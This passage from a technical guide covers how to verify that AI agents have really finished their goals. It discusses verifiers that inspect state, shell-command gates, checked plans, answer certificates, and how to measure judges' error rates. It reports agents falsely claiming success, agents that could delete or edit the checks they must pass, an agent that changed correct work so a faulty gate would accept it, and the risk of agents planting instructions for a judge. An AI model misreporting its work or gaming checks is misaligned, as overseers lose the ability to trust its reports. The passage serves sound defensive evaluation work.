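The team compared five verifiers, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 such episodes with 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many unmet criteria a verifier finds with how often its objections are right. One that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65, and the two that also inspected the final state scored 0.92. The team's own verifier, Sauron, which queries both the state and the record, scored 0.96.

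These verifiers differ in more than their sources, and another verifier with access to both sources scored only 0.52. In a more controlled test, removing the record lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15. Some cases in that test contained planted faults, many visible only in the record, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary work.

Sauron makes it harder to rely on a mistaken claim by accepting a verdict only if verified claims support it. An investigating model retrieves small parts of the state or record and proposes claims, each with the location of its source. The harness looks up each source again, compares exact values mechanically, and sends interpretations to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage. Dropping this verification reduced F1 by 0.03 and the cost by 40%, so a team with a tight budget could reasonably start without it.

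Other results suggest that access alone is not enough. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that tools and a restored copy of the environment raised judges' F1 by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026), which studied harmful actions rather than completion, found that a judge given both sources gathered less evidence than one restricted to the state.

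A judge that reads the agent's account may investigate less, as may have happened with the critics that read the full trajectory. It makes sense for the judge to inspect the state first and open the record only for requirements it can't check from the state.

### Letting a judge inspect the machine

Claude Code has an experimental reviewer, called an agent hook, that can use tools for up to 50 rounds before it decides whether the agent may stop. Anthropic recommends agent hooks when the decision depends on the state of the codebase, but prefers hooks that run a fixed command for production work. An agent hook times out after 60 seconds by default. Sauron averaged 1.7 minutes per episode when it graded ten episodes one at a time, so a thorough review may need a longer limit.

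A judge with tools can damage the work it is supposed to check. Sun and colleagues allow only a fixed list of read operations, reject arguments that could inject shell commands, and compare fingerprints of the inspected data before and after the check. On Android, they also save a snapshot when the agent stops. The verifier works on the snapshot, so a second check runs on the same state.

They also record the state of the application before the agent starts. Without that baseline, a judge that finds no file can't tell whether the agent deleted it or it never existed. The judge also needs a baseline for any goal defined as a change, such as "reduce the number of open tickets by half".

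With a shell, the judge could also do worse than return a wrong verdict, because it could act on instructions that the agent planted in a file. Park and Choi mention this risk but saw no case of it.

Finally, the judge needs a way to report that it couldn't determine whether a requirement was met. Sun and colleagues' verifier marks a requirement as met after one reliable reading of stored data and as unmet only after two separate refutations. Otherwise the requirement stays unknown, and the verifier may decline to give a verdict. Compared with a judge that read the supplied observations in a single call, the verifier reduced the rate at which failed runs passed as successes from 15.4% to 7.7% on Android tasks, from 27.9% to 13.9% on desktop tasks and from 24.8% to 5.4% on scientific software.

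Part of this reduction occurred because the judge declined to decide in 18–30% of cases, and the scoring counted those as rejections. In a goal loop, a verdict of "unknown" should keep the goal open until the agent or the user supplies the missing evidence.

### Matching the evidence to the goal

A useful rule is to choose evidence that would be different if the agent had failed, and that the agent can't change just by describing its work. A closing summary fails on both counts. The right source depends on what the goal promises:

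| The goal promises | Example | Evidence the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible content | The page has a form and at most 80 words of copy | The complete files |
| Working software | The test suite passes | A fresh result from an executed check, which the next section covers |
| A saved change | The calendar contains 14 new events | Read access to the application's own store, and its earlier state |
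| A procedure | The agent consulted the account before reporting | The record of tool calls and outputs |
| An effect on other people | More visitors sign up | A measurement that the agent can't alter, and a baseline |

Many goals need evidence from more than one row of the table. To check "Correct the report using the latest accounts", for example, the judge needs both the saved report and the record of which accounts the agent opened.

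Better evidence costs more. Grading one of the 100 personal-assistant episodes cost about $3 with Sauron and $0.76 with the verifier that read only the response. At $3 per verdict, checking after each of 20 turns would cost $60. It is much cheaper to have an inexpensive judge read the conversation after every turn and to run the full inspection only when that judge accepts the goal as met. The inspection can catch the judge's false accepts, but not its false rejects.

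A strict inspector can also wrongly reject finished work. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed the 65 verdicts on which Sauron and the human graders disagreed, and found that Sauron had interpreted the criterion more strictly in 48 of them. In a goal loop, such a disagreement would send the agent back to work it had already finished.

Another drawback is that checking sign-ups or payments requires giving the judge credentials for systems that may contain customer data. A read-only account limited to the relevant figures is usually enough, and the agent shouldn't have write access to where those figures are stored. Somebody also has to choose the figures for each service and maintain the connection, which is hard to justify for a one-off job whose result a person can check in five minutes.

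Goals are hardest to judge when their effects appear slowly. Park and Choi's simulator returned results immediately and without noise, but real sign-ups vary from day to day, and a search engine may take weeks to index a page. A judge that accepts only a measured increase could reject a good change because too few people have visited. It would also reject useful maintenance that was never meant to raise the figure.

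For such work, the task is better separated from its effect. The goal can end when the new page is live, passes its checks and has a working comparison with the old one. A person or a scheduled job can then check the sign-ups two weeks later and decide whether to keep the new page.

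## Requiring executed checks before completion

For some goals, the harness can detect unfinished work without using a model. If the user wants the test suite to pass, the harness can run the suite and keep the goal open while it fails. Hermes does this with shell commands. Two research systems from 2026 apply the idea to more of the goal. Goal-Autopilot attaches a check to every step of a plan, and Evidence-Carrying Termination recomputes the values in the agent's final answer.

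### A shell command before the judge

Nous Research calls such a command a quality gate. The user sets a goal and then adds the gate, for example:

```
/goal Make the date parser accept ISO week numbers
/goal gate add pytest tests/test_dates.py
```

When a turn ends, Hermes takes these steps:

1. It runs the gates. A gate passes if its command exits with code 0, the number by which programs conventionally report success.
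2. If a gate fails, Hermes doesn't call the judge. It sends the agent the exit code and roughly the last 3 KB of output as the next continuation prompt.
3. If every gate passes, the judge decides as usual and may still find that work remains.
4. After a failure, Hermes runs the command again at the end of the next turn, so an old result never decides the matter.

By default, each gate allows three retries and has a five-minute timeout. When a gate runs out of retries, Hermes pauses the goal. The user can then fix the problem by hand, remove the gate or resume.

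With a gate in place, the agent can't end the goal just by claiming that the tests pass. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that adding a judge after the gate can't increase false accepts, because unfinished work has to pass both. This holds however bad the judge is, even if text in the agent's reply manipulates it. However, the judge may reject finished work that the gate would have accepted.

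Strands Agents lets a developer replace the judge with a function. The documentation's example runs `npm test` and, if the tests fail, returns the last 4,000 characters of output to the agent. In this example, only the test result determines whether the goal is met, so anything the tests don't cover goes unchecked.

A retry cap is necessary because an agent can receive an accurate failure message and still not find a fix. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested checks that block policy violations by tool-using agents. On one task, the agent failed all five runs because it kept triggering the check instead of finding a permitted plan.

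Three retries is not many for long work, though. A large migration may leave the test suite failing for ten turns while the agent makes steady progress. The default, read literally, would pause that goal after about four turns, well short of its 20-turn budget. It seems better to start the agent with gates it can pass early, such as "the project compiles", and add the full suite near the end.

Skipping the judge also means that Hermes can't get a "blocked" or "wait" verdict. If the tests fail because a password has expired, the agent gets the same error until the retries run out. If they fail because a build is still running in the background, the user may have to park the goal by hand.

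Hermes also treats any non-zero exit code as evidence about the work, although the gate itself may be broken. A misspelt script name, for example, produces an error that the agent can't fix by improving the code. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish a broken gate from faulty work by whether the problem is in the developer's files or the agent's. Before the run, the developer lists the files that the agent may not write, including the gate's code and reference data. If one of those is missing, the gate reports an inconclusive result and the loop stops with an error. If the agent's own file is missing or unreadable, the gate rejects the work.

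### Goal-Autopilot: a check for every step

A gate includes only the checks the user thought to add. In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a model writes the checks for the whole goal before work begins. It compiles the goal into a state machine, here an ordered plan in which every state has a command that must pass before the run can advance. The model has to rewrite any state for which it can't supply an executable check.

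The harness then starts a fresh agent session for each unit of work and gives it only the saved state. The harness runs the current check, records the result, and advances or retries. A run can end as "done", which requires every check to have passed, or as a "stall", in which case the harness does not report success.

#### The no-false-success theorem

Let $G$ be the condition that the user's goal is really met. The plan has states $1, \dots, n$, and $g_i$ is the condition that state $i$ is supposed to establish. Deng makes three assumptions:

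- **Sound checks.** If the check for state $i$ passes, $g_i$ is true.
- **Enforcement.** The run can reach "done" only if every check on the path actually ran and passed.
- **Plan coverage.** The conditions together imply the goal: $g_1 \land \dots \land g_n \Rightarrow G$.

The theorem is that a run that ends as "done" has met the goal. Enforcement ensures that every check passed in such a run. Since the checks are sound, each $g_i$ is true, and $G$ follows from plan coverage. A check that wrongly fails doesn't invalidate the proof, because it only leads to a stall.

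The proof is short because nearly all of the difficulty is in its assumptions. It helps show where to look when a run goes wrong. Enforcement depends on the harness's code, which a developer can test, but soundness and coverage depend on checks that a model wrote for this particular goal.

The proof also requires each condition to stay true after its check, an assumption the theorem doesn't list. If the unit tests pass at step 1 and the agent breaks them at step 4, every check has passed once but the goal isn't met. Rerunning all the checks before accepting "done" would mostly fix this problem.

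#### When the plan drops part of the goal

In an early trial with seven small coding tasks, the checks for some tasks did not fully cover the request. The weakest model turned a request for `hello.py` into checks for a file called `hellopy.py` and left out the requested unit test. The agent created the misnamed file, every check passed, and the system reported success. In another task, the goal was a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions and rejects attacks, but the plan included only integer addition, and the agent delivered `return a+b`.

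Deng responded with an audit of the plan before any work starts. A 61-line script looks for obvious omissions, such as a filename that appears in the goal but not in the plan. If the plan passes, a model compares it with the goal to find subtler omissions. On the weakest model's seven tasks, the script removed all three false successes, but it also removed both true ones. The model-based audit blocked all seven plans, including one for a program that should count from 1 to 15 but was planned to count to 100.

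#### The 3,150 runs

The main comparison tested Goal-Autopilot, Reflexion and StateFlow on 70 tasks, running each task five times with each of three models. Reflexion has the agent reflect on its failures and try again. StateFlow uses a state machine like Goal-Autopilot's but doesn't require executed checks before "done". Fifty tasks were real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, and 20 were small functions with a known trap, such as joining file paths without letting an absolute path escape the intended folder. Each run was limited to ten minutes. Separate tests, which the agents never saw, determined the true outcome.

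| System | False success | True success | Correct work not reported as done | Stalled | Share of "done" reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 10 (0.95%) | 80 | 32 | 928 | 11% |
| Reflexion | 85 (8.10%) | 92 | 199 | 674 | 48% |
| StateFlow | 263 (25.05%) | 293 | 6 | 488 | 47% |

Deng's table lists 85 true successes for Goal-Autopilot, but the figure must be 80 to match both the total of 1,050 runs and the success rates in the text. Three runs counted as stalls also reported "done" and failed the hidden tests. Counting them as false successes raises the false-success rate to 1.24% and the share of "done" reports that were false to 14%.

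The plan audit stopped 866 of Goal-Autopilot's 1,050 runs before the agent did any work, so those runs couldn't end in a false report of success. Deng attributes the 24-point gap between Goal-Autopilot and StateFlow to the executed checks, because the two systems share a state machine, a control loop and a time limit. But the audit ran only for Goal-Autopilot, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of refusing most of the plans.

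The last column is a fairer measure because it excludes runs that stalled. By that measure, Goal-Autopilot's "done" reports were much more trustworthy than those from the other systems. This advantage disappears on the real software issues, where Goal-Autopilot completed none of the 750 runs correctly and all five of its "done" reports were false. On the trap tasks, its false-success rate was 1.67%, compared with 3.33% for StateFlow, a difference that could be due to chance.

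Goal-Autopilot had 253 fewer false successes than StateFlow, but also 213 fewer true ones. If a stall does no harm, Goal-Autopilot is the better choice when a false success does more than about 0.84 times as much harm as a true success does good. A false success probably does that much harm when an unattended agent merges its own code. But if the harm is more than eight times the good, it would have been better not to run Goal-Autopilot at all.

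### Evidence-Carrying Termination: recomputing the answer

Many goals end in an answer, such as a sales total or a list of the ten largest customers, instead of a program. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes that an agent may finish such a task only if it submits a certificate with its answer. The certificate lists each required value, the evidence it came from, and the operation that turns the evidence into the value. A program then checks the certificate without calling a model.

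The program relies on two other records. One is a trusted list of requirements, which specifies the values the answer must contain and the acceptable evidence and operations. The agent doesn't write this list during the run. The other is a ledger of receipts, in which the harness records what each tool call returned, whether it succeeded, and which entity and period it covers.

#### One claim, step by step

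Suppose, as a made-up example, that the task is to report the total March sales of a company's two northern stores. The ledger holds receipt r1, with $1,200 for the first store in March, and receipt r2, with $900 for the second. The agent submits this claim:

```
slot: march_total
value: 2100
evidence: [r1, r2]
transform: sum
```

The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It compares digital fingerprints to confirm that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger. It also confirms that the certificate fills every required slot and contains no forbidden extras.
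2. It looks up r1 and r2 and confirms that both calls succeeded and that the harness validated their results.
3. It confirms that there are two receipts, that they cover the two northern stores, and that both are for March.
4. It confirms that the requirements allow a sum here.
5. It adds 1,200 and 900, gets 2,100, and authorises completion.

The claim would fail at step 3 if r2 were the April figure, or at step 5 if the agent had written 2,300. In each case the verifier returns "continue" with a reason code, so the agent can fetch the right figure or correct the sum. An internal error in the verifier also blocks completion, so the check fails closed.

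#### Results with planted faults

Liu first tested the verifier on saved states from 36 synthetic tasks. Each task had one clean version and eight with a planted fault, such as a missing value, evidence about the wrong entity, or a citation of a receipt that didn't exist. The verifier authorised all 36 clean versions and none of the 288 faulty ones.

The main comparison critic authorised 252 of the 288 faulty versions. It was a weak baseline, because it decided these cases by fixed rules without calling a model and accepted seven of the eight faulty versions of every task. A rule that accepted the agent's "done" signal without checking scored the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the full record, was a stronger comparison. It authorised 56 faulty versions, but it also refused 18 of the 36 clean ones. It is well behind current models, so a newer critic might do better on both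 counts.

The study counts an answer as "unsafe" if it is unsupported, even if it is correct. A reference policy that knew the correct answers still authorised 144 of the 288 faulty versions. This strict definition is useful if someone will audit the answer later, but a user who only wants the right total may not care which receipt the agent cited.

In a second study, agents kept working after the verdict. The agents started each of 22 synthetic tasks six times, three times from an incomplete state and three times from a state that already had sufficient evidence. The comparison controller used the same rule-based critic but could also attempt a recovery when the agent was stuck.

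| Stopping policy | Premature stops from an incomplete state | Supported completions | Sufficient work sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 0 of 66 |
| Rule-based controller | 40 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 0 of 66 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 21 of 66 |

The five additional completions are too few to show that the certificate helps agents finish more work, but they suggest that, unlike Goal-Autopilot, it prevents few completions. The average number of decision turns per run nearly doubled, from 1.09 with the controller to 1.99 with the certificate. Each run also used on average 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds of model time, but cost only about a quarter of a cent more.

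### How far the guarantees reach

Both guarantees depend on a correct specification and accurate records. If the specification is wrong, Goal-Autopilot can complete the wrong plan. In the sales example, if the requirements don't mention refunds, the verifier will authorise a total that ignores them. A faulty or malicious component that writes false receipts to the ledger can also produce a certificate that passes every check, because the fingerprints only detect changes made after a record is written.

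The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Deng and Liu each evaluated their own system, and nobody has reported an independent reproduction of Liu's results. Liu acknowledges that the planted faults correspond closely to the verifier's own checks. This favours the verifier, since real tasks will contain errors that nobody planned for. In the live study, the verifier also allowed no premature stops on three kinds of fault not in the first study, but this covered only 18 runs.

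#### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how often hand-written gates are sound, using 57 agent loops from their own catalogue. They found 47 gates that could pass because there was nothing to check, all in code that had already passed review. With such a gate, an agent can delete the file being checked and finish on the first attempt. One gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known citations, so it never checked a fabricated case from a law reporter that wasn't on the list.

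After repairing the gates, the team damaged the agents' work in 209 ways and found no false accepts. They then froze the gates and tried new kinds of damage, and the gates accepted 23.3% of it. The first test found no false accepts mostly because the team had repaired the gates against the same test set. *VReAct* (2026) states that a deterministic check gives repeatable results but not necessarily correct ones, because it passes any error that its rule doesn't cover.

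Exit codes can mislead in the same way. In the first run of Deng's benchmark, a faulty setting kept the comparison agents from starting. Their scripts caught the error and exited with code 0, so the harness recorded every run as done. Deng noticed only because a false-success rate of 100% looked implausible.

A simple precaution is to run a new gate before the agent starts. A gate for a bug fix should fail at that point. If it passes, it may still help catch regressions, but a pass after the agent's work won't show that the agent has fixed the bug.

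The agent shouldn't be able to edit the gate either. Hermes stores the command with the goal, but the command usually runs scripts and tests in the folder where the agent works. It is safer to keep those files in a read-only location or restore them from a known version before each run.

#### Checks written by a model

Users will often ask an agent to write the gate, since few people want to write a test script for every goal. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving models the instructions for 222 tasks and having them write programs to distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checks that rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. Raising its reasoning effort made almost no difference.

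Most of the wrong rejections came from checks that rejected every solution. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. The check rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. The model's own tests didn't reveal the mistake because its sample solution also omitted the query, and it submitted the check before any correct solution had passed it.

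In a goal loop, a gate like this makes the goal impossible to complete, so the loop runs until it reaches the retry cap. Yin and colleagues suggest testing a check on one correct solution and then on other solutions the task permits. A new feature has no correct solution yet, but the user can at least read the check and look for requirements that aren't in the goal.

A model's checks also depend on what it sees while writing them. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement and an existing implementation, and asked for checks of the requirement. No agent produced faithful checks on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The agents tended to copy the implementation's behaviour, including details that the requirement left open. When the implementation violated the requirement, the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. An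 agent that writes its completion check after the code will probably build the same misunderstanding into both, so the check should be written first, ideally in a session that hasn't seen the code.

#### What a wrong rejection does to the work

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written programs with a model judge that could query the application. In a test with planted faults, the programs accepted 3.5% of the failed results, while the judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of the valid results, against 98.6% for the judge. On results from ordinary agent runs, where faults were less contrived, the judge was more accurate overall. The judge took about 21 seconds per check, against 0.6 seconds for the programs.

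The team then let the verdicts control agents partway through 44 runs. The harness delivered correct work to the user in 33 runs with program gates, 41 with the model judge and 42 with no check. In the no-check condition, the harness prompted the agent twice to finish the request and preserve completed work.

In one case, an agent correctly assigned issues to a company's current backend team. The checking program rejected the assignments because the program still contained an older team's identifier. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the result.

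These gates had two problems that a Hermes gate can avoid. The model had written each program for an earlier state of the data, and the agent learned that the gate had rejected its work but not why. In 33 cases the programs handled the new data without error, and 32 of those delivered correct work from both points at which the team tested them. Only one of the other 11 did. So a bad gate can be worse than none, and a gate should read names, identifiers and other values from the current system instead of storing them.

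### What commands can cover

Commands work best for conditions with a definite result, such as a build that succeeds, a file that matches a format or a response time below a limit. They can also enforce restrictions, such as leaving the tests unchanged. For the latency goal from the third section, a user could add three gates:

```
/goal gate add /opt/gates/latency.sh --runs 3 --max-p95 120
/goal gate add /opt/gates/correctness.sh
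/goal gate add git diff --exit-code origin/main -- benchmarks tests
```

The two scripts, which the user would have to write, sit outside the agent's working folder. The last command fails if the agent has changed an existing benchmark or test file. It doesn't detect new files, so a cautious user would check for those too.

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers reviewed 296 contributions in total and would not have merged about half of those that passed. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests written for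 one particular change may reject other valid solutions.

The gap between passing tests and working software tends to widen as programs get larger. In the experiments with visible and hidden tests described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Giving the agent more attempts didn't reliably close the gap. For a large goal, it makes sense to hide some tests from the agent and run them only after the gates and the judge have accepted the work. If the agent sees their output after every failure, they soon become visible tests.

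The judge should get the questions that no command can settle:

| Goal | What a command can check | What is left to a judge or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce checkout latency | Benchmark results, correctness tests, unchanged test files | Whether the gain would hold under real traffic |
| Fix a bug | A test that failed before the change and passes now | Whether the change fixes the cause or only this one case |
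| Port a module and update its documentation | The build, the tests, no remaining references to the old module | Whether the documentation describes the new behaviour correctly |
| Report sales figures | Every required figure is present and follows from recorded evidence | Whether these were the right figures to ask for |
| Write a research report | Required sections exist and cited files can be opened | Whether the sources support the conclusions |

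In the last row, the commands cover so little that passing them is almost no evidence of the report's quality. They are still worth running because they take seconds and can catch a draft with a missing section before the judge reads it. But the false-accept rate for such a goal will be close to that of the judge alone.

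## Measuring the judge's errors

The judge decides whatever the commands can't settle, so a team should measure how often the judge is wrong before letting a goal run overnight. The test should use cases whose true outcome the team already knows, and it should report false accepts and false rejects separately, because overall accuracy is a poor guide. In a goal that takes 20 turns, 19 of the 20 verdicts should be "continue", so a judge that never accepts anything scores 95% even though it never recognizes that a goal is met.

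### Building the test set

Each test case is the end of one turn, saved with exactly the input the judge would receive. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Collect turns from real goals. Include ordinary unfinished turns, unfinished turns in which the agent says it is done, and turns after which the work really is complete.
2. Label each case from the state of the environment, for example by running hidden tests or querying the database, and ignore what the agent said about it.
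3. Run the production prompt and parser on every case about five times.
4. Divide the false accepts by the number of unfinished cases, and the false rejects by the number of finished ones. Keep the two kinds of unfinished turn apart, and count unreadable verdicts separately.

One coding run can supply many labelled cases, because a team can replay it. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, re-executed the recorded commands of coding agents in a sandbox without calling the model. They saved the patch after each command and ran the benchmark's hidden tests on every distinct version. Replaying also reduces the number of tasks needed to compare stopping rules, since every rule is tested on the same runs. Detecting a 2-point change in the share of solved tasks took 56 tasks with replays, against about 1,200 with fresh runs. But a replay only shows what would have happened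 if the run had stopped earlier, not what the agent would do after a false reject, because the judge's reason for rejecting the work changes the agent's next step.

The labels can be wrong too. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a separate model reviewed coding patches on which the judges and the tests disagreed. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted, and for 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected. A model's review doesn't overrule a test, but a person should check such disagreements before counting them as judge errors.

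If a team has too few failed runs, it can plant faults in correct ones, as long as it also tests the judge on the originals. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gave a mid-sized judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. The judge flagged 34–76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. Its input was identical to that of the clean runs, so it could not have detected the faults and was flagging clean runs at the same rate. Subtracting that rate reduced the apparent detection to zero.

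The judge also needs retesting when the agent changes. Li found that judges accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often. On the same tasks, the rate was 21–26 points higher for the better half of 35 agent configurations than for the weaker half. A judge that passed its test with an older agent may therefore accept more of a stronger new agent's failures.

### How many cases are enough

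With $n$ independent cases and a true error rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If a judge rejects 20 of 100 finished cases, its false-reject rate probably lies between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to tell a usable judge from an unusable one.

Measuring false accepts on ordinary turns takes more cases, because the rate has to be low. Two false accepts in 100 unfinished cases are consistent with a true rate from 0.6% to 7%. For a 20-turn goal, the arithmetic below turns that range into a 10–75% chance of stopping early, which is too wide to be much use to the team. If a judge makes no false accepts in 150 cases, the team can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 2%. Measuring a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 cases.

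A reasonable first test has 100 finished cases, 150 ordinary unfinished turns and 100 turns in which the agent falsely claims to be finished. Ten turns from one goal provide much weaker evidence than ten turns from different goals, since the judge may misread the same condition every time. Running the judge five times on one case shows how stable its verdict is, but still counts as only one case.

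### What repetition does to the error rates

The risk of a false accept accumulates over a run. If the work is complete only after turn $k$, a judge with a false-accept rate of $a$ per unfinished turn has $k-1$ chances to stop it early:

$$P(\text{stopped early}) = 1-(1-a)^{k-1}$$

With $a$ = 2% and $k$ = 20, this is about 32%. To keep it below 5%, the judge would need a false-accept rate of at most 0.27% per turn. Demonstrating this would take about 1,100 unfinished cases with no errors.

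Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects finished work with probability $r$. The loop runs at least one extra turn with probability $r$, at least two with probability $r^2$, and so on. The expected number of extra turns is the sum of these probabilities:

$$r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

At $r$ = 20%, this gives the quarter of a turn mentioned earlier.

Both results assume independent errors, but a judge that misreads the condition once will probably misread it every turn. Li describes a misreading of this kind in customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Its airline and retail policies forbid agents from calling a tool and answering the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation. The benchmark's reward doesn't depend on the rule, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited it in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful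 conversations. In a goal loop, an agent with this habit could get the same objection after every turn until the budget ran out.

In an extreme case, the 20% comes entirely from one goal in five whose condition the judge always misreads. If the agent finishes the work on turn 5 of a 20-turn budget, that goal wastes 15 turns and the other four waste none, so the average is 3 extra turns per goal instead of 0.25.

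With false accepts, the same dependence reduces the share of goals that stop early. If the 2% false-accept rate comes entirely from one goal in 50 that the judge accepts immediately, only 2% of goals stop early, not 32%. So for the same average rates, differences between goals make the first formula too pessimistic and the second too optimistic.

Rerunning the judge gives some idea of how much of its error is random. When Li sent the same patches to three judges a second time, 88–92% of the verdicts were unchanged. Wrong verdicts may be more common among the unstable cases, so a team should calculate the unchanged share for wrong verdicts alone. A more direct test is to let the loop continue for five turns after the work is finished and count the goals that the judge never accepts.

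### What published tests have found

Advani's study, which found that judges follow the agent's tone, used 9,876 public τ²-bench conversations from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted the failures by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed a success that the database contradicted. The share was 45–48% for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated user could also check the state.

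The five judges read about 300 of these conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed; guessing would score 0.5. Rewording the prompt to warn that agents sometimes claim work they haven't done did not raise any judge's score above 0.65, so a judge given this warning still needs to be tested.

Advani repeated the experiment on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps. The agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent wrote "success". Three judges read lists of the agents' calls to the apps and had to distinguish these runs from the failed runs in which the agent wrote "fail". None scored above 0.54, but a judge that correctly called every run incomplete, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. The result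 is therefore weak evidence of whether a judge can recognise finished work.

#### Error rates of current judges

Few studies report both error rates for judges like those in goal loops. The closest match is *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026). After each τ²-bench retail conversation, the agent's own model read at most the last eight messages, without access to the database, and decided whether to accept the result. Li's judges read either a software issue and a patch, or a policy and a whole conversation. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more elaborate judge for web agents, the Universal Verifier, and compares it with human labels on two sets of runs.

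| Judge | Work judged | Failed work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model (Zhang, Xu and Chen) | Retail service | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini (Li) | Airline and retail service | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol (Li) | Airline and retail service | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini (Li) | Code patches, median of 35 agents | 66% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol (Li) | Code patches, median of 35 agents | 40% | 22% |
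| Universal Verifier (Rosset and colleagues) | Web tasks, two sets | 1% and 8% | 32% and 31% |

The cheap judge in the top row is clearly better than no judge. It caught 83 of 137 failures and cost less than one cent per conversation. But the conversations covered only 16 tasks, so its error rates on other work could be quite different.

A judge's general ability doesn't predict whether it will tend to accept failures or reject successes. GPT-6 Sol was by far the strictest judge of service conversations, yet it accepted 40% of failed patches. Claude Opus 5.5 fell between the two OpenAI models on the conversations, with both error rates at 25–28%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found that one model tended to reject good runs on phone tasks while another tended to accept bad ones. Park and Choi's text-reading judge and the record-reading critic in Liu's study made both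 kinds of error.

None of these rates applies to every turn in the formula, because the judges mostly saw runs that had already ended, when the agent's work looked most finished. A false-accept rate of 39% is plausible for turns in which the agent presents unfinished work as complete. The rate should be far lower on a turn that ends with "I'll do the other three files next".

The false-reject rate may be higher than the table suggests when the judge decides whether a coding agent should continue. In an experiment by Yang, Xue and colleagues, the judge was a fresh call to the agent's own model, and its verdict was to continue on 160 of 272 patches that were already correct. A simple rule based on the number of passing tests did better.

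#### Judges that did well

On one of its two sets of runs, the Universal Verifier has the lowest false-accept rate in the table. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the criterion against them, giving them precedence over the agent's claims. It agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other. In one of the two sets, the annotators reconsidered their labels after reading the verifier's reasons and changed 16.6% of them, nearly always because they had missed a failure.

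It still rejected almost a third of the successful runs, which would keep many finished goals open. The runs came from Fara-7B, a small agent. If Li's finding about stronger agents holds for web tasks, the false-accept rate would be higher with a stronger agent.

Simpler judges can do well when they see the right evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports that a plain prompt with 48 screenshots reached 90.9% accuracy on 931 phone runs, matching or beating most of the purpose-built methods. The human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences.

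Judges also do better on single explicit criteria than on whole goals. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria for 100 phone runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports similarly high agreement for a judge that assessed each subgoal separately by majority vote, but counts cases that people found ambiguous as agreement. But if a goal has ten criteria and the judge has a 95.7% chance of getting each one right, independent of the others, it gets all ten right only 64% of the time.

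### Using the results to improve the loop

#### Change the prompt

The error list often suggests what to change. If many false rejects cite a rule that isn't part of the goal, as about a third of GPT-6 Sol's false rejects of Claude's conversations did, the prompt should cover only the completion condition. If the judge misses faults in the middle of a run, it may not be checking for them. In Mohammadi's scripted support desk, a judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply flagged runs with hidden faults 69 percentage points more often than clean runs. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. The gain will be smaller in real runs, which are messier.

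Changing the prompt adds little or nothing to the cost of a verdict, but it takes staff time. Rosset and colleagues needed 32 experiments over three weeks. The team should tune the prompt on half the cases and report the error rates on the other half. Otherwise it will repeat the mistake of testing repaired gates against the faults that guided the repairs.

#### Change the model

Switching to a stronger model may only trade one kind of error for the other. When Rosset and colleagues switched an older web judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, false accepts on one set of runs fell from 45% to 10%, but false rejects rose from 24% to 44%. A second older judge showed the same pattern. The switch can still be worthwhile for unattended work, but the operator pays the new model's price for every verdict.

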